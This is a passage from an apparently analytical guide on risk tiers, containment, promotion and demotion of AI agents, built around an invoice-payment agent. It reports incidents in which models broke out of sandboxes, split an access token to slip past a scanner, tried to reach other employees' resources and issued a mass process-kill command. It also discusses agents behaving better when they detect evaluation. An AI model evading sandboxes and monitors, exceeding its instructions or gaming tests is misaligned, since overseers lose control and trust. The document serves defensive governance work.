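| Purpose | The payment system blocks unmatched invoices | A documented purpose, with any action outside it treated as a failure | Both, so staff investigate even a harmless attempt |
| Shutdown | Stop the agent, revoke its access, freeze the queue | A tested way to continue the work | Both, with staff who practise paying urgent invoices by hand |
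| Validation | The team tests the controls | More independent validation for serious consequences | Testers from outside the accounts team |
| Model supplier | Evidence about systems the bank cannot inspect | An entry in the Irish subsidiary's supplier register | Both |

The guidance would not justify removing anything from the second column. The OCC's wording is permissive, so a bank that followed only the framework could decide it didn't need to phone suppliers, and then pay the $4,200 packaging invoice into a thief's account.

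Regulation makes a larger difference to version 2. Suppose the Irish subsidiary reuses it to read invoices from self-employed builders who want a loan against unpaid bills, and to rate how likely each builder is to repay. The agent still only reads, and its credentials have not changed, so a security team would leave it in the middle tier. But it now assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, which the EU lists as a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, the subsidiary will need to assess the effect on the builders' fundamental rights before it starts using such a system, and meet the other duties too. If it adopts FSI-AgentGov, the trigger for lending decisions puts the agent in Zone 3 immediately. An inventory that recorded only tools and credentials would show no change, so the entry also needs a line for the people the agent's output affects.

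## How a more capable model changes the tier

The tiers described so far depend on an agent's environment, privileges and reach. Two agents can match on all three and still need different containment, because a more capable model can find more uses for the same access and keep trying for longer.

Suppose the accounts team runs two copies of version 2, the agent that reads documents and tickets, on different models. Both can run scripts and find the old ticket that contains a payment token. The weaker model reads the ticket and carries on with its task. The stronger one might recognise the token, work out which system accepts it and write a script to use it. Both copies have the same reach graph, but the stronger model is more likely to follow the path to the payment system.

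### More routes and more attempts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this happening with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark where the goal is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions call for a submission on GitHub, which the sandbox blocked. Earlier models gave up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published its results on GitHub.

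In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the whole token was never visible to the scanner. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

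A simple calculation shows why persistence matters. If each attempt to get past a control has a probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model that gives up after five tries gets through about 5% of the time, and one that makes 300 tries gets through about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a capable model may learn from each failure, which would raise its chances further. But if no route exists, the chance per attempt is 0, however many times the model tries. Revoking the token in the ticket therefore protects the payment system from any model that finds the token, while a filter that looks for tokens works only until a model thinks of splitting one.

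### How developers classify capability

Many AI developers have policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. METR counted twelve such policies in one edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. For cybersecurity they are:

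- **High:** the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Critical:** with tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

A model rated High needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because it could attack from inside the laboratory. The framework includes OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets.

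These thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model far below High could still send $4,200 to a thief, so a low rating doesn't justify dropping the ordinary controls. The ratings are more useful as a rough guide to how easily a model could defeat those controls, though OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because better tools and software can bring out more of a model's ability.

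OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, adds a scale for loss of control. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory, but it is useful for containment because it shows when a particular control stops being reliable.

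OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes its attention to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) during internal use. But the commentary objects that the framework generally does not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which weakens the commitment.

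### The long-horizon model's return

OpenAI paused internal use of the long-horizon model after the incidents, which its existing tests had not predicted. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and gave users a clearer view of each session. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because each action may look acceptable on its own.

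To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

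These examples support the monitor less than OpenAI's summary suggests. The command did no damage only because it timed out, and the same behaviour with version 3's access to payments could be serious. OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but does not report how many sessions that covers.

### The restrictions on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access. Acting before the rating was certain makes sense because a Critical model could do harm while testers were still confirming its abilities.

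The framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI's actual pause was narrower. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. The company also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

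The new requirements depend on both the model and the work:

| Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High |
| Monitoring of all other use with tools | Astra |
| Strictest security safeguards | Astra, cyber models and all other cyber-related work |

Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Hacking tests get the strictest safeguards even with a weaker model, because the task itself makes an attack more likely.

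OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If a likely breach of a critical boundary triggers an alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra meets the Critical threshold. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and in August it promised a revision. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so outsiders have no single standard for judging the restrictions.

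The restrictions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. Because the argument covers both the system and its context, a safety case written for Sol in one sandbox would not automatically cover Astra in the same sandbox.

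In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

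*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research workload that runs a model as an agent. A system called Control Room enforces part of this process. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. These jobs now need a written argument behind them, though given what OpenAI wrote in September, the approved cases may fall short of the standard in aviation.

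Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model's output, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A fast shutdown limits a long attack, but it cannot replace a control that blocks a destructive action before it starts.

### A grid of capability and environment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company judges its protections against a model's "capabilities and access" at each stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. When employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, so alignment and system-level controls become more important.

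An organisation that uses AI models can apply the same idea to the three settings. The grid below is an illustration, not a standard. Each row adds to the controls in the row above it.

| Model's cyber capability | Isolated non-production | Shared service | Privileged or cross-system production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | Connection check before each run | Separate identity, requester's rights, tenant separation, rate limits and attributable logs | Limits and approvals enforced outside the model |
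| High | Virtual machine; no services shared with live systems | Monitoring of whole tasks; no command line unless the task needs one | Agent proposes irreversible changes, and a separate system makes them |
| Critical, or not ruled out | Second independent network barrier; supervised escape test; live monitoring | Highest-tier credential controls; monitoring that can stop a task | Agent can read only what the task needs and has no direct write access |

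A list of environments gives every isolated test the same light controls, on the assumption that the model cannot break the isolation. The grid makes that assumption visible. The Hugging Face breach began in an environment that would have looked low-risk on a list. A stronger model changes the controls most in the isolated column. It changes them less in privileged production, because even a weak model with payment rights can do irreversible harm there, and the controls should already assume that somebody is manipulating the agent.

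The grid also shows where extra spending has little value. Version 1 of the invoice agent needs only the connection check if its model is rated below High. If the model is rated Critical and the agent has a command line, it also needs a second barrier and an escape test. An agent that can only read invoices and return text has far fewer routes out, so the team could justify lighter safeguards.

Most companies cannot test a model's hacking ability, so they must rely on the developer's rating when they choose a row. If the developer has not published one, evidence from outside testers can help, and the team should choose the stricter row when in doubt. A cyber rating can also miss how long a model can keep working at a task, so a model designed to work for days may need the controls of the next row even if its rating is the same as a chatbot's. The team has to check the row again whenever it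 replaces the model.

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations to set industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore be a poor way to choose a row in the grid, but whether developers can reliably monitor the model is a good question to ask a supplier.

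### Whether better alignment earns looser limits

A better-aligned model is less likely to misuse its access, so it might seem to need less containment. The Preparedness Framework gives this argument some support. For a given route to severe harm, it lets OpenAI rely on one or more of these claims about a model:

- It cannot carry out the harm autonomously.
- It applies human values reliably in new situations.
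- It follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Human and AI oversight detects and prevents the harm.
- The system's design and permissions keep it from acting.

In principle, strong enough evidence about a model's values could make up for weaker containment. OpenAI's stages work partly this way, since a model must pass a safety review before it gets broader access.

Evidence strong enough to rely on is hard to get. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the behaviour it wants. The long-horizon model had passed through OpenAI's existing checks before it broke out of its sandbox. OpenAI also finds that more capable models are harder to monitor, so the evidence may be weakest for the models that could cause the most harm.

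Assessment by outside evaluators should help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Neither evaluator has published its report yet.

Even convincing results would leave some risks. Alignment does not stop a thief who steals version 3's payment credential and uses it without the model. A well-intentioned agent could also pay the packaging invoice because it believes that the false new bank account is real and the supplier is waiting for the money. According to A News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it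 far exceeded human understanding.

Evidence of alignment is therefore a better reason to relax supervision than to widen access. If a model has a good record on similar tasks, a team could let it make more of its reversible changes without approval, or tune its monitor to interrupt less often, as OpenAI did with the long-horizon model. Short-lived credentials, blocked network routes and payment limits should stay, because they also protect against theft and honest mistakes.

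## Moving a deployment up or down a tier

The three versions of the invoice agent could be stages in the life of one product. A promotion gives a deployment more authority, which usually puts it in a higher risk tier with stricter controls, and a demotion takes authority away. A deployment can also change tier without anyone deciding to promote it, for example when an update adds a new action to one of its tools. An organisation therefore needs evidence before it grants authority, and a way to detect when a deployment has gained authority unintentionally.

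### Readiness levels and evidence

Two proposals from 2026 connect an agent's authority to the evidence for it. Neither is a standard, and neither comes with validation results. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating business agents published in July, defines five readiness levels. The last column matches them to the invoice agent:

| Level | What the agent may do | Closest invoice agent |
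|---|---|---|
| 0: Experimental | Run in a sandbox, with no production access, sensitive data or tools that change anything | Version 1 |
| 1: Assisted | Retrieve and summarise approved information, while people take every action | Version 2 |
| 2: Supervised | Prepare actions that a person must approve | A version that only drafts payments |
| 3: Controlled | Carry out limited actions within enforced boundaries | Version 3 with a low payment limit |
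| 4: Assured | Carry out approved workflows, with continuous monitoring, proof that the controls held, and periodic reviews | Version 3 with all its controls tested |

In Sure, evaluators score the agent from 0 to 4 on twelve dimensions, such as tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails, rather than using a separate list of evidence for each level. A score of 3 means software enforces the control while the agent runs. A score of 4 means the organisation also monitors the control and can replay its decisions. High-risk dimensions need at least a 3 before production. The evidence includes a list of who may authorise what, a register of tools, the test scenarios and a record of the deployment decision. High-risk deployments at Levels 3 and 4 also need a formal evaluation.

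In one of Sure's examples, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but company policy requires a second person's approval above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but the system must hold it and save a receipt that shows who asked, which rule applied and what was missing. The evaluators then add the approval and replay the request, which should now go through. Without the replay, a system that blocks every payment would pass the test. Sure gives the agent higher scores with these controls than without them, but the scenario is invented, so the scores are not measurements.

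Level 0 is too strict in denying the sandboxed agent any tools that change anything, because the team then cannot find out how the agent handles payments before it reaches a live system. Version 1 should be able to use a dummy payment service.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a lifecycle with six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has required documents and a gate, and a system that fails a gate returns to the previous phase. The amount of evidence depends on the harm a failure could cause:

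- **Low:** a light self-assessment is enough for tasks whose results people can easily check, such as finding information.
- **Moderate:** tasks such as scheduling need standard evaluations and automated monitoring.
- **High:** where harm is significant but recoverable, the organisation needs extensive structured tests and documented human oversight.
- **Critical:** where harm is irreversible, it also needs a formal safety analysis, independent attack tests, any approval the law requires, and a person who can intervene in time.

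Syed and colleagues, who acknowledge that their framework has no empirical validation, put managing financial accounts in the High tier. But version 3 should have at least the independent tests from the Critical tier, because a payment to a thief may not be recoverable.

### From version 1 to version 3

Suppose version 1 has read invented invoices accurately for two months, and the accounts team now wants it to pay suppliers. Going straight to version 3 would add live data, text from outsiders and access to money all at once, and if something went wrong, the team would struggle to tell which change had caused it. It is safer to run version 2 first, then a version that drafts payments for a person to release. The last promotion, from drafting payments to releasing them, could go like this:

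1. **Request.** The accounts team asks for authority to release payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers, for invoices that match a purchase order. A request for "more autonomy" would give the reviewers nothing to test. OpenAI's expansion gate also requires the team to document credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions still need approval.
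2. **New reach trace.** The team redraws the reach graph with the payment credential in it. It finds that the credential can also edit suppliers' bank details, so it asks for a narrower one before continuing.
3. **Failure tests.** Against a dummy payment service, the team tries duplicate invoices, false bank details, hidden instructions and a policy engine that stops responding. It also practises its response to a compromised tool and an attempted leak, two drills that OpenAI recommends before broad autonomy.
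4. **Named approver.** The finance director reviews the evidence and signs the decision. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for gradually widening an agent's autonomy, promotion requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and an agent can never promote itself.
5. **Limited release.** The payment system allows the agent 20 payments a day, which limits the daily loss to $10,000. A person checks every payment the same day.
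6. **Review.** After a month, the team compares the payments with bank statements and suppliers' complaints.
7. **Expiry or renewal.** The authority ends after three months unless the finance director renews it on the basis of recent results.

The review has to count outcomes as well as approvals, because an approved action can still be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a code change that a team accepts and then immediately reverses because it breaks the live system. If reviewers approve more of an agent's work unchanged while reversals also rise, that is evidence against promotion and may be a sign of approval fatigue.

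An agent should also have a separate record for each kind of action. A thousand correct payments show little about whether it can safely change a bank account. Some actions may never qualify to run without approval. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a tool from their company, Pheo, that sorts agents' actions into 33 classes and always requires approval for 13 of them, however good the agent's record is.

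### What a clean trial shows

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 independent test payments without an error. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent makes no errors in 1,000 trial runs, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trial cannot rule out 0.3%. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 payments a month would get about three wrong. Those errors would cost at most about $1,500 with a limit of $500 per payment, or about $15,000 with a limit of $5,000. A clean trial may therefore justify a small limit but not a large one.

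Short trials show much less. Taneja and Weber point out that the common rule of ten clean approvals cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a team must require 299 clean trials to have less than a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails 1% of the time. Rare actions may never produce enough evidence. If the company changes two suppliers' bank accounts a month, a year without failures gives only 24 cases and an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate.

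The runs also have to be independent. If the team makes 1,000 test invoices from 20 templates and each template always gives the same result, the trial amounts to only 20 tests, and the bound is about 14%.

A supplier's claim of "0% failures" needs similar care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI developers' published results and finds that they count different things. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. A percentage without a count may also hide rounding, since four failures in 1,000 runs (0.4%) round to 0%.

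A deployment's risk also depends on what the agent retains between runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes an agent that must start again after each failure from one that keeps its progress. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The agent that must start again needs about 1,000 tries at the whole attack on average, while the one that keeps its progress needs about 30 attempts at individual steps. A trial that wipes the agent's memory after every run could therefore make a deployment with lasting memory look much safer than it is.

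Even a well-designed trial only shows how an agent performs under the trial's conditions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability. The results from version 1's sandbox may be accurate and still not apply to a live payment system, where invoices are messier and some are fraudulent. If one live invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no fraud, so the agent could pass without facing the situation that worries the company most. Thieves can also change their methods after the trial, so the team needs to test fraud deliberately rather than wait for it to appear in a sample.

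Human supervision creates a similar problem. If a clerk corrected the agent's mistakes during the trial, the clean result reflects the work of both, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform without the clerk.

The evidence is weaker still if the agent can tell it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation. If the agent recognised 900 of the 1,000 runs as tests and behaved better in them, only the other 100 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, the trial would give no bound on its behaviour in live use. Realistic tests help, and the agencies recommend varying their timing and whether other agents are present. But the team usually can't know how many runs the agent recognised. The payment system's limits should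 therefore stay after a clean trial, because they work the same way whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

### Gates, phases and expiry dates

OpenAI's expansion gate applies before an agent's reach increases. Besides reviewing the documents in the request, the security team must understand the added authority, confirm that somebody approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery still work. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants of authority to permanent ones. It does not set a number of test runs or a length of time for passing the gate.

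In the six cyber agencies' phased approach, called progressive deployment, continuous evaluation determines when to expand an agent's access and independence and when to roll them back. This covers demotion more directly than OpenAI's gate, but the agencies also leave each organisation to set the thresholds.

Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security leaders, is more specific. It divides actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class in a workflow its own level of autonomy:

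- **L0:** a person does everything.
- **L1:** the agent gives advice.
- **L2:** a person approves each action before the agent carries it out.
- **L3:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **L4:** the agent acts alone, and a person audits its work afterwards.

Version 3 could search invoices at L4, pay up to $500 at L3 and edit supplier records at L2. A promotion in one class would not affect the others.

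Each workflow also has an accountable person and an expiry date. If nobody renews the workflow by that date, every grant above L2 drops to L2. Events can reopen a decision earlier. In one sample entry, an agent disconnects computers that may be infected, and a person approves each disconnection. After a quarter without errors, the agent can qualify to disconnect up to five workstations per incident on its own. Two wrong disconnections in a quarter are a reason to return it to L2.

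Of these approaches, the matrix protects best against forgotten permissions, because the agent's authority drops at the expiry date unless someone renews it. Its promotion rule is weaker, because a quarter without failures might contain ten actions or ten thousand. With only ten, the upper bound on the failure rate is the same 25.9% that Taneja and Weber warn about. An organisation that uses the matrix should set a minimum number of actions as well as a time period.

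The drop to L2 also applies to reading, so if version 2's entry expired, a person would have to approve each of its searches. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to make the accountable person renew promptly, but a busy manager may renew without looking at the evidence. Zeltser therefore suggests counting renewals that record no evidence. The guide reports no results from organisations that have used the matrix.

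Classifying actions one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. Changing a supplier's bank account is a "write", because the agent can restore the old number. But if the agent makes a payment before anyone notices the change, restoring the number does not recover the money. Zeltser gives a single action that spans several classes the lowest of their levels, but this rule does not cover two separate actions in a row, so the team still needs to check combinations in the reach graph.

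### Changes that reopen the decision

A tier applies to the whole deployment, so a deployment should be reclassified when it gets a new tool, credential, data source, model or environment, or when an existing credential is given a wider scope. Test results from the old model may not apply to the new one.

A connector update that adds a write action is also a trigger, but it is easy to miss because nobody at the company requests it. OpenAI advises keeping newly added actions disabled until the responsible owner has reviewed them. A script could compare each connector's current actions with the approved list every night and block anything new.

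Syed and colleagues add policy changes to these triggers, and Shajari includes changes in the outside world. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent under certain market conditions. When the market becomes much more volatile, the test results no longer apply, and the agent should lose some of its authority even though its model, tools and credentials haven't changed. A wave of fake invoices in the industry could have the same effect on the invoice agent.

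A series of small approvals can also carry a deployment past its tier. Suppose version 2 goes through these changes:

| Month | Change | Why it looks small |
|---|---|---|
| January | It may correct suppliers' phone numbers | It can already read the records |
| March | It may draft payments | A person releases each one |
| May | It may release payments under $500 that match a purchase order | The amounts are low |
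| July | An update extends its editing permission to the whole supplier record | The update looks routine |

By July, the agent can change a supplier's bank account and then pay money into it. Nobody has approved that combination, because each reviewer compared the request only with the previous month's permissions. The $500 limit can grow in the same way. If the company raises it by 50% every quarter, it passes $5,000 after six increases.

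To prevent this, reviewers should compare each request with the last full classification and apply the scoring rules and hard gates to the deployment as it would be after the change. In this example, a hard gate on releasing payments would have put the agent in the highest tier in May, and the team would have had to restart the full promotion process. The expiry date also helps because renewal requires someone to review all the permissions together.

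### Taking authority back

Demotion should be faster than promotion because, for an agent like version 3, a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. Under HAIF, a critical error or two cycles in a row with an error rate above the threshold triggers an immediate demotion, and any team member can start a demotion without formal approval.

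Software can trigger some demotions. Under *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent loses a level when repeated tests or live results cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, a pattern of human overrides triggers a review and possibly a demotion. Automatic demotion needs a fallback, because otherwise an attacker could stop a company's payments by causing enough errors.

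A tier change also needs to apply to actions already under way. Suppose an agent queues a $400 payment on Monday, and on Tuesday the company lowers its limit to $100. If the payment system checked the limit only when the payment entered the queue, it will still send $400 on Wednesday. To prevent this, Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches that number to every approval. Just before sending the money, the payment system compares the approval's number with the current one and rejects the payment if they differ. Shajari tested this in software with a simulated trading broker, so the results show that the mechanism can work in one setting, but not how reliable it would be in a live finance system.

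Version 3's tier falls only once the payment system rejects its credential, whatever instructions the company gives the agent. Zeltser suggests tracking how long the company takes to reach a decision after a triggering event, and how long it then takes to make the change in the tools. A delay of a few days may be tolerable for a low-risk permission, but a one-day delay in revoking version 3's payment credential could cost the company the full daily limit.

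## The case for stricter containment, and its limits

The controls in the higher tiers have a price. Payments wait while somebody phones a supplier, and an agent with narrow access leaves some questions unanswered. The argument for paying that price, but only where the possible loss is large, has five premises:

1. Agents sometimes act wrongly.
2. Wider reach raises the possible loss.
3. Some losses are permanent.
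4. Limits outside the agent reduce loss more dependably than instructions to it.
5. Controls cost time and usefulness.

The first four would justify the strictest containment for every agent, but the fifth is the reason to have tiers. If controls were free, a company could apply the same ones to a sealed test and a payment agent without classifying either.

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS support the first two premises. The owners eventually recovered their data in both cases, so a payment to a thief or a leaked customer record is a better example of the third.

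Microsoft explains the fourth using the first version of Azure SRE Agent, which ran its policy checks on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. A check there can inspect a command before it runs, but the agent can also read, change, stop or bypass the check. Limits enforced outside that machine can fail too, as they did when a connection stayed open during Irregular's tests. However, a company can test a network block with a script before each run, whereas an agent that obeyed an instruction in one run may ignore it in the next.

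### One harmful event a year

Suppose each version of the invoice agent causes one harmful event a year. The amounts are invented. Version 3 can reach $5 million, 60% of which the company could not recover.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable loss per year | $100 | $30,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Loss left by a detector that stops 90% of it | $10 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
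| Loss the detector prevents | $90 | $27,000 | $2,700,000 |

If the detector costs $20,000 a year to run, it saves 135 times its cost on version 3, barely more than its cost on version 2 and only a small fraction of it on version 1.

Even with the detector, version 3 loses $300,000 a year. With a $50,000 cap on the total it can pay before a person checks the account, it would lose only $30,000, or 60% of the cap. To match that, the detector would have to stop 99% of the loss, or a better model would have to reduce harmful events from one a year to one a century. Microsoft also says that better models will make mistakes rarer but won't limit the damage when one happens.

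The cap also makes the agent less useful. If the company pays suppliers $2 million a month and checks the account four times a month, the agent can handle only about 10% of the money, and people have to release the rest.

The average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. A detector might prevent 90% of the loss in every event, leaving the company to lose $300,000 each year. Or it might catch nine events in ten and miss the tenth completely, so that the company loses nothing for years and then $3 million at once. Both average $300,000 a year, but a company with $1 million in reserve survives only the first pattern of losses. The cap limits the loss from any one event to $50,000, even if the company recovers nothing.

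### Autonomy, recoverability and reach

Nagaraj and Lee make this kind of argument mathematically. They would tier agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius, which correspond to the three factors in their formula for expected harm.

Autonomy is the number of steps, $T$, that an agent takes between human checks. If each step has a chance $h$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action is $1-(1-h)^T$, the same formula as for repeated attempts to get past a control. When $h$ is small, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles this probability. With a 0.5% chance per step, it rises from 4.9% for 10 steps to 9.5% for 20. Nagaraj and Lee write that the increase is more than proportional, which is inconsistent with their own formula.

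Recoverability is the chance of noticing the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing it once noticed. Version 3's losses are 40% recoverable, which could mean a 50% chance of noticing a bad payment in time and an 80% chance that the bank then returns the money. Severity is the size of the loss multiplied by the unrecoverable share.

Their measure of reach, the blast radius, includes permissions the agent normally leaves unused, because an attacker may activate them.

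They also warn against multiplying the averages of the three factors, because one attack can worsen all three by making a harmful action more likely, hiding the evidence and giving the agent more access. In their simulation of a customer service agent, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the twofold gap is not a measurement. But it shows how a company could underestimate its losses even with the right average for each factor.

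### The preventive boundary

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that some irreversible harms are unacceptable however good detection and recovery are. The organisation needs a preventive boundary for these harms, which is a control that makes the harmful action impossible.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1% of sessions. Let $\theta$ be the smallest irreversible loss, $p$ the chance of one in a session, and $\tau$ the point where the worst cases begin, here 0.99. Without prevention, the expected shortfall is at least

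$$\theta \times \min\left(1, \frac{p}{1-\tau}\right)$$

In their example, an irreversible loss costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions. The company will accept an expected shortfall (the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions) of $2,500. Out of 10,000 sessions, the worst 1% is 100 sessions, and about 59 of those will have an irreversible loss. Even if the other 41 cost nothing, the average over the 100 is at least $29,500, nearly twelve times what the company will accept.

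The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that review and recovery do not affect irreversible losses. Under that assumption, the total loss can never fall below the irreversible part, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic. Changing the assumptions shows how far the result extends.

If irreversible losses happen in fewer than one session in 2,000, the formula gives less than $2,500 and no longer proves that prevention is necessary. The result therefore covers only irreversible harms that are large or frequent enough compared with what the company will accept, though the paper's abstract states it more broadly.

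Nagaraj and Lee concede that if reviewers block a share $q$ of the irreversible actions, the bound shrinks to $(1-q)$ of its original size. Many of the simulated losses are well above the $50,000 minimum, so the expected shortfall from irreversible losses in their simulation is about $148,000. To reduce that to $2,500, reviewers would have to block at least 98.3% of the harmful actions. The claim that prevention is necessary then becomes a claim that review must be almost perfect, which a company can test. The original bound also assumes that reviewers block no irreversible actions, but in the paper's first simulation they do, with a 90% chance of stopping each harmful one they examine.

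**The meaning of prevention.** The chapter that contains this proof lists human review and limits on blast radius among the controls that cannot replace prevention. A later chapter counts a confirmation step, a settlement delay and a hard limit on trade size as prevention. The $50,000 cap on version 3 could therefore go in either group. The practical test is whether a control acts before the loss becomes permanent.

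The later chapter also has a result about monitoring. If irreversible events happen at a rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one in a period $t$ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

however good the monitoring is. At one event a year, that is a 63% chance in any given year. This result assumes that the action is instantaneous and that monitoring cannot change the rate. The second assumption leaves out one of the main uses of monitoring. If an alert on Monday leads the company to revoke the agent's credential, the agent can't make a bad payment on Tuesday. The result therefore applies to an event that comes without warning, or one where nobody acts on the warning.

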